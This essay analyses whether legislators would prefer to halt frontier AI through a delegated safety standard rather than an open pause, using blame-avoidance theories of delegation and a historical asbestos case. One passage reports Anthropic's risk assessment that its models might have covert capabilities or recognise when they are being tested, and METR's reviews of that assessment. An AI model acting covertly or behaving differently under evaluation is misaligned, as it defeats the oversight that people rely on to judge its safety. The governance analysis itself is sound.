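# Blame avoidance and delegation: whether legislatures would sooner halt AI through a technical standard than through an open pause

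## Two ways to write an AI halt into law

Modern legislatures often delegate, which means they give an agency the power to make binding rules or decisions. They pass a statute that names a goal, such as safe aircraft or clean water, and leave the agency's staff to write the requirements that firms must meet. Political scientists disagree about why. Some see delegation as a form of blame avoidance, which is what officeholders do to reduce the blame they receive for losses. On this view, legislators delegate so that voters will be angry with the agency if a requirement turns out to hurt. Others think legislators delegate because agencies know more, or because a majority can agree on a goal more easily than on its details.

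Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders think the risk of humanity losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. Their concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A legislature that agreed with them could pass an open pause, a statute that explicitly orders AI development above some line to stop. It could instead require developers to meet a safety standard before they continue. If no developer can currently meet the standard, the result is a de facto halt, even though the law never orders one. A legislator who wants to escape blame has an obvious reason to prefer the safety standard, but it is much less clear whether that reason is strong enough to decide votes.

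### From statute to binding rule

A statute can settle a matter on its own. If Congress forbids the sale of leaded petrol after a certain date, a refiner can read the law and know what to do, and no official has to exercise much judgement before the ban takes effect. In many other statutes, Congress states an aim and authorises an agency to make rules. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that those rules can carry the force of law. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that an agency making rules under such a grant "stands in the place of Congress and makes law".

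An agency cannot carry out the instruction "set standards that ensure safety" until it decides which harms count, how unlikely they must be, what evidence a firm must provide and who will check it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, sets out most of the steps for making those choices binding, and presidents have added others by executive order.

The agency drafts a proposed rule. If the rule is significant, the agency sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that checks whether it fits the president's policy. If the economic stakes are large, the agency must also show that the benefits justify the costs. It then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change the text.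 It sends the final version back to the White House office, then publishes it in the Federal Register with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and replies to the comments. With some exceptions, the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike it down because it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority, violates the Constitution or was made through a faulty procedure.

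The Congressional Research Service observes that the more precise a statute is, the less discretion the agency has. A directive to "ensure safety" is so imprecise that an agency could write a rule that every current developer meets, or one that none of them meets, and defend either as an interpretation of the statute, though a court might find one of those interpretations unreasonable.

### Two hypothetical bills

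Members of Congress proposed bills of both kinds in 2025 and 2026, but real bills contain so many other provisions that they make poor examples. Two invented bills show the difference more clearly.

> Bill A. No person may train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. This Act expires three years after enactment.

> Bill B. No person may train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the Agency finds that the developer has shown the model to be safe. Within one year, the Agency shall set by rule what a developer must show. The prohibition applies while that rule is in force.

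Training is the computing-intensive process that produces a model, and the number of operations it takes is a rough measure of its scale. The figure is a placeholder. The only assumptions are that the next generation of leading models would exceed it and that both bills carry the same penalties.

Bill A is an open pause. It delegates very little, because inspectors have to count operations but no official has to judge whether a model is dangerous. Bill B delegates that judgment to an agency. A developer who satisfied the agency could train a model of any size, so Bill B becomes a de facto halt only if the agency requires more evidence of safety than any developer can provide. That depends on the state of the science and on how strictly the agency interprets the word "safe".

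### Why Bill B could stop development today

Bill B demands what other industries call a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines one for AI as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles already used safety cases, but it was largely unclear at the time what one for a frontier model would look like. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. Fourth, for much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to the judgement of credible AI advisers.

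Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published something close to a submission under Bill B. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes a long chain of claims about misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate much of the possible harm. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. For instance, the models might be better at covert action than it believes, or might recognise more often than it believes that they are being tested. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its February report, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts.

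METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

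Given those judgements, an agency applying Bill B could have approved the models that Anthropic had in July if it took "safe" to mean "low-risk on the best available estimate". If it treated other developers the same way, the bill would have halted nothing. But an agency that took "safe" to mean "catastrophe confidently ruled out" would have had to refuse approval on the same evidence. Whether Bill B halts AI therefore depends on the burden of proof, which the bill leaves the agency to choose.

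Under the strict reading, later applicants would probably have a harder time making their case. An argument based on limited capability weakens as models improve, and Bill B applies only to models above its line. Applicants would also have to make their case before training the model, whereas Anthropic was writing about models it had already built and tested.

One review is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry. Jurkovic and colleagues described theirs as relatively lightweight. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it redacted nothing. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which concerns a different danger, the use of AI to speed up AI research. Its reviewers also agreed that catastrophic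 risk was low, but they found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the same danger.

Anthropic concedes much of this. When it revised its safety policy in February 2026, it wrote that the science of model evaluation could not yet give conclusive answers. On biological risk, for example, its models passed most of the quick and easy knowledge tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. But those results weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high, either. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that no company makes public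 safety claims that adequately cover all the important questions. In her view, the field lacks even the basic prerequisites for discussing safety standards.

So an agency that wanted to write a strict rule would have ample grounds for one but no ready-made text. In its revised policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make "a strong case for safety", which is close to what Bill B requires. But the company says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations or safeguards would be enough, and it accepts that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, describes the recommended test as a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. That demands less than ruling catastrophe out, and a developer might meet it by showing that rivals'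 models already pose the same danger. GovAI adds that Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendation unilaterally. An agency under Bill B would have to pick one of these tests, or invent another, and make it binding on everyone.

### Where the bills differ

| | Bill A | Bill B |
|---|---|---|
| What legislators vote on | A ban with an end date | A duty to show safety, with the test left to an agency |
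| Who announces the stop | Congress and the president, at enactment | The agency, through its rule and its refusals |
| Who can end it | Congress, by a new statute; otherwise it lapses after three years | The agency, a court or Congress |
| What a voter sees | A vote for a ban | A vote for safety and, later, an agency's decision |

Legislators who vote for Bill A know that it will stop training above the line, while those who vote for Bill B know only that it may. One member could support Bill B expecting careful developers to satisfy the agency, and another could support it expecting that none will.

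Bill B also does not guarantee that the halt begins on a particular day. The rule might appear a year after the vote, and the public might not recognise it as a halt until the agency rejected its first applicants. Some developers would see that they could not pass and never apply. After signing the bill, the president gets another chance to shape the outcome when the White House office reviews the draft rule, and an administration that disliked the prospect of a halt could press for a laxer test. If the agency missed its deadline, no development would stop in the meantime, although a court can compel an agency to act if it delays unreasonably.

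The bills differ even more in how they end. Bill A lapses after three years whether or not anyone has learned how to make the models safe, and Congress would have to pass another law to shorten or prolong it. Bill B has no end date. A favourable finding would let one developer resume while its competitors waited. The agency could relax its rule for everybody, but it would have to go through notice and comment again. A court could also end the prohibition by vacating the rule. Congress could intervene too. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* lists ordinary legislation, the fast-track procedure of the Congressional Review Act, and a ban on spending money to develop, finalise or implement a rule. Under Bill B, a spending ban could backfire, because an agency with no money to review applications could not approve any, and the prohibition would still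 stand.

A voter might lose a job because a laboratory has cancelled its next model. Under Bill A, that voter can look up who voted to forbid the training. Under Bill B, the voter finds an agency's refusal, then the rule behind it, and only then a vote for safe AI that may be several years old. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of delegation object more generally that the officials who write regulations do not answer to the electorate as directly as members of Congress do.

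The two bills can be compared on enactability and accountability. A bill is enactable if it can win the votes and the signature it needs to become law, whether or not it is wise. Accountability is voters' ability to learn who made a decision, hear the reasons for it, and reward or punish the person who made it. The bill that is more likely to pass may also provide less accountability, because anything that makes a halt hard to connect with a legislator could help Bill B pass and would also leave voters with nobody in Congress to hold responsible.

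## The case that legislators delegate to shift blame

Congress can forbid a practice by statute and leave prosecutors and injured parties to enforce the ban in court. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, asked why it so often sets up an agency instead. He pointed out that many politicians in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries did not see agencies as the natural way for government to intervene in the economy, as many observers later did. He also noted that Congress still did much of its regulating through taxes and subsidies.

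Earlier writers had offered four kinds of reason why legislators delegate to agencies. Legislators may believe that agencies are better at regulating than courts are. They may want to escape the burdens of regulating directly, including the political ones. They may hold an ideology that favours giving power to administrators. Or they may be unsure how regulation will turn out. Fiorina drew no firm conclusion about which of these mattered, and he thought most of them could be true at once. He was more dismissive of two familiar answers, that modern problems are too complex for legislators and that legislators are too busy, because he thought politicians find the time and master the detail when they have an incentive to.

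### The legislator's calculation

The blame-shifting argument comes from the second reason, the wish to escape political costs. Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson (1982), in *A Theory of Legislative Delegation*, restate Fiorina's version of it. In it, a member of Congress is voting on whether courts or an agency will enforce a regulation whose content is already fixed. She knows exactly which constituents the regulation will help and which it will hurt. If courts enforce it, she gets all the credit from the winners and all the blame from the losers. If an agency enforces it, the agency takes some of each. She will prefer the agency if it would take mostly blame, and the courts if the agency would take mostly credit.

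A little algebra makes the argument easier to test. Let B be the credit she would get for voting for the rule directly, and C the blame. After delegation she keeps a share b of the credit and a share k of the blame. A direct vote is then worth B − C to her, and delegation is worth bB − kC. She prefers delegation when

(1 − k)C > (1 − b)B.

The left side is the blame that delegation takes off her and the right side is the credit it costs her.

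Suppose the rule would limit pollution from power stations. A well-organised association of lakeside hotels has lobbied for it, and everybody else in the legislator's district would pay slightly more for electricity. If she voted for the rule directly, she would gain 6,000 votes from the credit and lose 10,000 from the blame, a net loss of 4,000, so she would oppose the bill. Now suppose that if an agency issues the rule, she keeps 70% of the credit, because the hotel owners know who helped them, but only 40% of the blame. She would then gain 4,200 votes and lose 4,000, a net gain of 200, so she would support a bill that delegates the rule to the agency.

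The invented numbers in the first row of this table are the ones just used. The other rows change one or two of them.

| Situation | B | C | b | k | Direct vote | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised winners, scattered losers | 6 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −4 | +0.2 |
| The same, with heavier losses | 6 | 12 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −6 | −0.6 |
| Credit and blame shift equally | 6 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −4 | −1.6 |
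| Scattered winners, organised losers | 6 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −4 | −4.6 |

With heavier losses she still prefers delegation to a direct vote, but she votes no because in this example she loses nothing by doing so. With the shares held at 0.7 and 0.4, delegation turns her from an opponent into a supporter only when the blame is between 6 and 10.5. Below that range she would vote for the rule openly, and above it too much blame would still reach her through the agency for her to support delegation.

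When credit and blame shift equally, delegation reduces her loss but cannot turn it into a gain. The account therefore requires the agency to absorb a larger share of the blame than of the credit, and in the first row it only just does so. If she kept 45% of the blame instead of 40%, she would lose a net 300 votes and oppose the bill. Experimenters who ask how much blame voters still assign to a legislator who delegates are, in effect, trying to measure k.

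Fiorina's original choice was also narrower than the one in Bill B, because his agency only enforces a rule that Congress has already written. Aranson and colleagues point out that writing a rule and enforcing it are separate matters. Congress can have an agency enforce a very precise statute, or leave a court to work out what a vague one means. They extended the argument to agencies that write rules, where a legislator can also say that she never chose the limit.

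### Why credit might stick when blame does not

Organised groups follow legislation closely. A trade association that spent two years lobbying for a bill knows which members supported it, even if an agency later issues the rule and announces the benefit. Scattered consumers who pay a few pounds or dollars more have little reason to find out why. Aranson and colleagues use this difference to explain the gap between b and k. When the winners are organised and the losers are not, delegating to an agency lets a legislator keep the winners' gratitude while the losers blame the agency.

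The same reasoning counts against delegation when the winners are scattered and the losers are organised. Swimmers who enjoy a cleaner river may thank the agency, while the owners and workers of a paper mill remember who voted for the law. In the last row of the table, delegation leaves the legislator with 2.4 in credit and 7 in blame, which is worse than a direct vote. Fiorina therefore expected Congress to rely more on precise statutes and courts in such cases, which he thought included much of the new social and environmental legislation of the time. Aranson and colleagues doubted this, partly because they thought he overstated the public benefits of those laws and overlooked the firms that profited from them.

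Their doubt follows from a broader suspicion of regulation, which they argued mostly delivers private benefits to particular groups at everyone's expense, for example by shielding established firms from new competitors. Delegation makes those benefits easier for legislators to supply, so they supply more. It also lets members earn credit in a way that a statute enforced in court does not. A constituent struggling with an agency's procedures can call their member of Congress, who intervenes and wins the voter's gratitude. Fiorina had noticed that this gives members a perverse incentive to create regulatory burdens so that they can relieve constituents of them. Members can meanwhile attack the agency in public for its inefficiency. Its officials never stand for election and can tolerate far more unpopularity than a politician can.

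Aranson and colleagues wanted courts to revive the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional principle that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to others, so that people hurt by a regulation would know whom to vote against. Their article offers a theory and some historical examples but does not test the theory. They concede that the blame-shifting model works best when legislators know who will gain and lose and only one identifiable group is affected, whereas most agencies arise from conflicts between several groups, such as railways and lorry firms.

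One objection is that if a regulation makes most voters worse off, a challenger can win votes by explaining that the incumbent created the agency responsible. Aranson and colleagues answer that this seldom happens, because voters respond only to losses large enough to notice, and no candidate gains much from campaigning against small harms spread over the whole country. That is plausible for a small rise in electricity bills, but much less so for a factory closure, where the loss is large and sudden and local reporters will ask why it happened.

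In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold used the term "traceability" for how easily a voter can follow a loss back to a particular legislator's vote. The legislator is fairly safe from blame unless voters can perceive the effect, connect it with something the government did, and see what their own representative contributed.

An agency weakens the second and third links, as it would for the voter who loses a job under Bill B. Legislators can also weaken the links without an agency, by postponing the costs until after an election or spreading them so thinly that nobody notices them. An electricity customer whose bill rises slightly may blame the price of gas even if Congress wrote the limit into the statute. Delegation adds little protection in that case because the first link is already missing. It should matter most when the loss is obvious,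 but obvious losses also give journalists and rival candidates the most reason to reconstruct the rest of the chain.

### Negativity bias and the spread of costs

Until the mid-1980s, political scientists mostly assumed that legislators win re-election by claiming credit for welcome results. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions, because voters have a negativity bias that makes them more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains.

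This changes C in the legislator's calculation. Suppose the pollution rule does 6 units of good and 5 of harm, and voters react twice as strongly to a loss as to a gain of the same size. The blame is then worth 10, so a direct vote for the rule loses 4,000 votes even though it does more good than harm. Negativity bias can therefore push a legislator towards delegation even on policies that would benefit her constituents overall.

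Delegation is only one way to avoid blame. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* (Twight, 1991) lists eight strategies that Weaver identified, and the power-station rule illustrates all of them.

| Strategy | What the legislator might do |
|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Persuade the committee chair never to schedule the bill |
| Redefine the issue | Propose that the Treasury pay for the filters, so that nobody's bill rises |
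| Throw good money after bad | Keep subsidising an old plant to put off its closure |
| Pass the buck | Have an agency set the limit |
| Find a scapegoat | Blame the last administration for the state of the lakes |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Stay silent until the rule is sure to pass, then support it |
| Circle the wagons | Get the leaders of both parties to announce the deal together |
| Limit one's own discretion | Forbid exemptions in advance, so that no plant can ask her for one |

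Delegating to an agency passes the buck, and it can provide a scapegoat later. But several of Weaver's other strategies need no agency, and the first produces no law at all. A legislator who mainly wants to avoid blame may well do nothing. Weaver's theory thus explains why a legislator who has to act would want somebody else to make the decision, but not why she would act in the first place.

Whether legislators seek credit or avoid blame depends on how a policy spreads its costs and benefits. Weaver expected them to claim credit when constituents as a whole would see themselves as better off. When a policy would bring large net benefits to one group of constituents and large net costs to another, he expected them to focus on avoiding blame. Twight adds that the total loss matters less than the loss to each person. A tariff may cost consumers more than it earns producers, but each consumer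 loses so little that legislators can boast of it.

Legislators sometimes give up credit that they could easily have had. *Automatic Government* (Weaver, 1988) examines indexation, the practice of raising benefits in line with inflation by a fixed formula. By then, programmes making up more than a third of the federal budget had such formulas. Without them, members of Congress could have voted for popular increases in Social Security, the public pension, and taken the credit every time. If members had cared only about credit, they probably would not have adopted the formulas. They may have wanted to avoid blame, but some may instead have feared a bidding war in which Congress approved increases that they thought unaffordable, and a formula protects against that too.

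### When passing the buck fails

A quarter of a century later, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) examined how well these strategies had worked. One success was closing military bases. Nobody in Congress wants to close a base in their own district, so Congress set up commissions to draw up lists of closures and allowed itself only to accept or reject each list whole. In several rounds, the closures took effect automatically unless Congress voted to stop them. A commission that included some elected politicians also produced the basis for the 1983 Social Security legislation. That commission nearly failed, and the programme was within months of being unable to pay full benefits.

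But Weaver found that such commissions failed far more often than they succeeded. The Bowles-Simpson commission on the federal deficit did not get the supermajority it needed to formally submit its proposals to Congress. On taxes and benefits, members of Congress feared that a commission might recommend something they disliked and could not block, so they refused to give its proposals a protected route to a vote. Weaver concluded that buck-passing works best where the parties do not differ much on substance but need a "collective fig leaf" to cover an unpopular cut.

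The simple inequality leaves this out because its legislator cares only about votes. If she also cares about the policy, she will consider what the agency is likely to decide. Delegating is a bad choice for her if she expects the agency to do something she thinks disastrous, even if it takes 60% of the blame.

A legislator's share of the blame also depends on more than the form of the law. Weaver describes an American politics in which parties, interest groups and partisan media put great effort into pinning blame on their opponents, and he thinks close elections and polarisation have made this worse. A legislator may choose an agency expecting to keep 40% of the blame, but a well-funded opponent could raise her share to 60%. In the power-station example, that would turn a gain of 200 votes into a loss of 1,800.

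An automatic procedure also does not bind the people who created it. Several European countries have adopted formulas that cut pensions as lifespans lengthen, so that ministers need not announce the cuts. According to Weaver, Swedish and German politicians softened the impact of their formulas before elections. Voters who know that legislators can suspend a painful mechanism can blame them for not doing so.

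### Delegation as a lottery

Uncertainty about what an agency will do can stop legislators from delegating to it, but Aranson and colleagues, building on Fiorina, argue that it can also help a delegation pass. For example, Congress might be setting a pollutant limit between 0 and 20 parts per billion. It could write 10 into the statute or leave the number to an agency whose decision nobody can predict. If every value is equally likely, the average outcome is also 10, yet a majority might still prefer to delegate.

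That happens when legislators are risk-acceptant, meaning that they prefer a gamble to a certain result of the same average value. In a simplified case, they can either set a compromise limit of 10 or leave the decision to an agency that is equally likely to choose 0 or 20. An environmentalist member rates a limit of 0 at ten points, a limit of 10 at three and a limit of 20 at nothing, because she considers a half-measure nearly as bad as defeat. A pro-industry member's ratings are the reverse. The compromise is worth three points to each of them, while delegating is worth five on average. Both therefore vote to let the agency decide, and each can tell supporters that it will probably choose the limit they want.

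If each had rated the compromise at seven, both would have voted for it. The result depends entirely on how legislators feel about a middling outcome. Standard economic models usually assume that people dislike risk, but Aranson and colleagues suggest that people with intense preferences, who often get involved early in regulatory fights, commonly accept it.

The main example is the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created the first major federal regulatory commission to oversee the railways. Members of Congress disagreed about what its central clauses meant. Representative Dibble complained that some colleagues supported a phrase because it meant one thing, and others because it meant "exactly the reverse". The senators who negotiated the final text said the courts would settle a disputed phrase. Railway executives were unsure whether the commission would be friendly to them. Progressives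 saw dangers in a commission but preferred it to the courts, with which they had had bad experiences. A majority eventually accepted these risks and passed the act.

The episode shows how vague wording can hold a coalition together, but it isn't clear that avoiding blame was much of a motive. Members who cannot agree would have reason to leave the question open even if no voters were watching. Aranson and colleagues treat the two motives as complementary, since a legislator can take credit for acting and leave the agency to disappoint one side or the other.

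### Before and after the blame arrives

Officeholders can start avoiding blame long before anything goes wrong. If they foresee trouble, they may try to keep a problem out of sight or arrange for someone else to be responsible if it surfaces. Delegation usually happens at this early stage. An officeholder who hands over a decision also gives up credit if it turns out well, so delegating makes most sense where failure is likely or would be very unpopular.

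Reactive blame avoidance starts once the public is angry. The officeholder denies responsibility, defends the decision, launches an inquiry or dismisses a subordinate. By then the officeholder can't create an agency and convincingly claim that it was in charge all along, but can shift blame to an agency that already exists.

Legislators who denounce an agency at a hearing are plainly using it to deflect blame, but an earlier legislature may have created it for quite different reasons. Attempts to avoid blame in advance are hard to observe, and when they succeed there may be no scandal to study. Researchers can look for them by comparing policy areas with different risks of blame, or by examining the arguments legislators made when they created an agency.

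### Asbestos in Congress, from the 1920s to the 1980s

Twight's study applies these ideas to asbestos, a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral whose dust scars the lungs (asbestosis) and causes several cancers, usually decades after exposure. She theorises that legislators claim credit with an industry while the public does not understand the harm, and switch to avoiding blame when they can no longer prevent people from understanding it. In the meantime, they make it harder for voters to learn what the government is doing or to organise against it, for instance by giving laws misleading names or disguising their costs.

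In the asbestos industry's early decades, legislators had little reason to hide their support for it. Congress put tariffs of 10 to 40 per cent on imported asbestos products, and congressmen passed samples around at hearings and admired them. By 1921 the industry had grown from about a hundred workers to some 20,000.

By the early 1940s much of the government knew that asbestos was dangerous. The Public Health Service had documented asbestosis among asbestos workers in 1935 and 1938. A Navy medical officer wrote in 1941 that he was certain the Navy was not protecting its men as it should. Even so, about 4.5 million people worked around asbestos in wartime shipyards without any warning. If legislators avoided blame as soon as officials knew of a serious harm, policy should have changed then. Instead the government subsidised asbestos mining in the 1950s, and between 1967 and 1977 Congress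 approved 200 contracts to sell asbestos from the national stockpile. The Bureau of Mines did not print the word "asbestosis" in its yearbook until 1964.

Asbestos disease takes 20 to 40 years to appear, so the victims could not yet perceive the effect, the first link in Arnold's chain, let alone connect it with a vote on tariffs or stockpiles. Twight dates the change to around 1970. By then, wartime shipyard workers were falling ill, and their lawsuits attracted press coverage. Congress then passed laws that gave agencies broad powers over such hazards, including the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

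The Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut its workplace asbestos limit from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air in 1971 to 5 in 1972, then to 2 in 1976 and 0.2 in 1986. But a worker breathes in 6 to 10 million cubic centimetres of air during a shift, so the 1972 limit still allowed 30 to 50 million fibres. The agency ignored fibres of 5 microns or less, and until 1986 it aimed only to prevent asbestosis, even though much lower exposures could cause cancer. Twight thinks this suited Congress very well, because voters saw the limit fall, the industry kept loopholes that only a specialist would spot, and members could blame the agency if anyone complained.

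In 1979, a congressional committee summoned the chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and berated him over asbestos in hairdryers. A study for the commission had found asbestos in about 100 consumer products, including hand-held hairdryers, and the commission had chosen not to pursue the matter. The committee summoned him after a television station had hairdryers tested and reported asbestos in one in five. This is a clear case of reactive blame avoidance, but it does not establish that Congress created the commission seven years earlier in order to shift blame to it.

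Comparing two sets of asbestos rules from the Environmental Protection Agency is more informative. The agency prohibited "visible emissions" of asbestos from factories, although experts knew that fibres too small to see were highly toxic. Congress let the rule stand. But Congress fought the agency over asbestos in schools, which was a much simpler and more alarming subject. It passed laws in 1980 and 1984 to pay for detection and removal, and when the Reagan administration resisted, members publicly blamed the agency. One congressman said in 1984 that it was popular in an election year to "heap all kinds of abuse on EPA".

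In 1986 Congress went further and ordered the agency to write rules on how schools must deal with asbestos. The agency asked a committee of interested organisations to draft them and promised to propose whatever the committee could agree on. This let Congress blame the agency and the agency blame the committee. But the case fits the theory less well than Twight suggests. As the issue became more visible, Congress left the agency less freedom to do nothing. If legislators usually delegate to avoid blame, one might have expected Congress to leave more to the agency.

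In 1984 the agency began trying to use its powers under the 1976 act to ban asbestos products altogether. Industry and the White House budget office delayed the effort for years, and the agency issued a ban only in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991. Twight notes that some critics thought the ban absurdly late and others thought it excessive, and she finds both criticisms compatible with her theory. This is a weakness, because a theory that can accommodate regulation that is too late, too weak or too strict is hard to prove wrong from a single case.

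She acknowledges that the workplace agency's record also reflected its own structure, pressure from the White House and the values of its staff. She infers what Congress wanted partly from its failure to overrule the agencies over long periods, although a legislature can leave a rule alone because its members are divided, busy or uninformed. She also accepts that seeking credit and avoiding blame can be impossible to tell apart, since a member could vote to protect schoolchildren from asbestos for either reason. *On credit and blame*, a later research note in *Policy Sciences*, similarly complains that analysts across the field often invoke the two concepts without understanding them well.

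The need for expertise could also explain the delegation, and it is just as hard to rule out. Somebody had to decide how to count fibres under a microscope and what concentration was dangerous, and a Congress with no fear of blame might have given that job to specialists too. The asbestos record shows that members benefited from delegation and exploited it when trouble came. To show that they delegated in order to avoid blame, a researcher would need votes on which avoiding blame and obtaining expertise favoured different choices.

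## What blame shifting predicts for an AI halt

The calculation for a vote on a pollution limit also applies to Bill A, the open pause, and Bill B, the safety standard. Here B is the credit a legislator would get from people who want AI development stopped, and C is the blame she would get from people a stop would hurt. As before, b and k are the shares of that credit and blame she keeps if she delegates, here by voting for the standard. Leaving the law unchanged is worth 0 to her. Assume first that everyone expects the agency to read "safe" so strictly that Bill B would stop development as surely as Bill A. The numbers are invented and stand for thousands of votes.

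| Case | B | C | b | k | Open pause | Safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unpopular halt, losers mostly blame the agency | 6 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −4 | +0.2 |
| 2. Popular halt | 12 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +8 | +6.8 |
| 3. Unpopular halt, losers trace the vote easily | 6 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −4 | −4.8 |

If most members of Congress are in Case 1, only the standard passes, and only narrowly. When the halt is popular, both bills pass, but each member gains 1,200 more votes from the pause than from the standard, because delegating would give up 3,600 votes of credit to avoid 2,400 of blame. In Case 3 neither bill passes, and the standard is worse for a member than the pause because it gives up credit and removes hardly any blame.

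Fiorina wrote about regulation in general, and the advocates who compare AI pauses with AI standards do not build on his theory. Applying it to these bills is therefore an inference, and what it predicts depends on which case a real halt would resemble.

### Who would lose, and whom they would blame

The most direct losers from a halt would be the few rich, well-advised companies that train models near the frontier, and their investors would lose too. In *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing AI, Leicht expects a ban on building data centres to crash the AI market. A ban on training might do the same. A crash would also hurt the pensions and savings of people who have never thought about AI.

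Delegation would protect legislators from angry savers only if investors underestimated how strict the agency's standard would be. Investors trade on the rules they expect, so if they expected a strict standard, share prices would fall when Congress passed Bill B, and news reports would connect the fall with the vote. If they expected a lenient one, prices would fall only when the agency published something stricter, and savers would be more likely to blame the agency.

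Users would probably add little to C, because neither bill withdraws a model that people already use. An export-control order did so in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira discussed the order with two podcast hosts. One host had found the model notably better for his work, while Shapira said an older one would still satisfy him. They criticized the administration, which Shapira accused of changing its reasons from day to day, rather than Congress, which had given the executive its power over exports. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode is consistent with a low k, but Congress had not voted on the order, and the three commentators are not a representative sample of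 voters.

Workers who fear that AI will replace them might welcome a halt, while those who build data centres would lose work. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), many politicians in both parties used to champion data centres, partly for the sake of construction jobs and local unions.

Companies and ordinary voters would trace the blame differently, so a single value of k can't describe both. Suppose the legislator keeps 90% of the blame from companies, whose lawyers read bills, and 30% of the blame from scattered voters. Companies cast no votes, but they can pay for advertisements that turn voters against her. With B at 6, C at 10 and b at 0.7, the standard gains her votes only if companies account for less than a fifth of the total blame. They account for a sixth of it in Case 1 and all of it in Case 3. A company that knows whom to blame can also pay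 to tell everybody else, which would raise the 30%.

Some developers might not oppose a halt. Nathan Labenz, one of the podcast hosts, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were at least open-minded about a coordinated slowdown, though not one as haphazard as the Fable order. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that his company had temporarily paused some training. A leading company might prefer Bill B to Bill A if it expected to satisfy the agency before its competitors did. The standard would then be easier to pass for a reason unrelated to blame.

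### Whether a standard can hide a halt

The companies themselves are unlikely to misunderstand Bill B, because industry advocates who read audit clauses closely would also notice a clause that forbids training without approval. When some New York lawmakers wanted to add third-party audits to the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, the pro-industry policy site Project DisCo objected to the clause in detail. It argued that auditors would find it as hard as developers do to detect critical harms in advance, so a permanent audit requirement would add costs without demonstrably improving safety. It also pointed out that the European Union's code of practice lets developers choose internal assessments.

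They would also notice what happens when the agency is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a government evaluation before each release. The evaluator could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore have force only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up. Under Bill B, once the rule is in force, delay hurts the developer, because training stays illegal until the agency makes a finding. Companies would have strong reason to lobby for a default that lets training proceed when the agency is late, and if they won, Bill B would no longer be a halt.

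An AI company can understand that a bill's technical standard would halt its work and still fail to persuade voters that their representative caused the halt. She can say that she voted for safety and that the company failed the test. Blame shifting could therefore protect her from public anger even if it deceived no lobbyists, but the industry could still spend money against her.

### Arguments over which is easier to pass

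The idea behind Bill B predates the current fight over pauses. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed that AI developers, like manufacturers in other high-risk industries, should have to show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, later suggested such a requirement as a way to write a ban into law. His institute had called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

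In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira asked Tegmark how a law could define what it banned. Tegmark replied that it didn't need to. He said companies would have to convince independent experts that a system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrow the government, and the regulator would turn away any company that could not.

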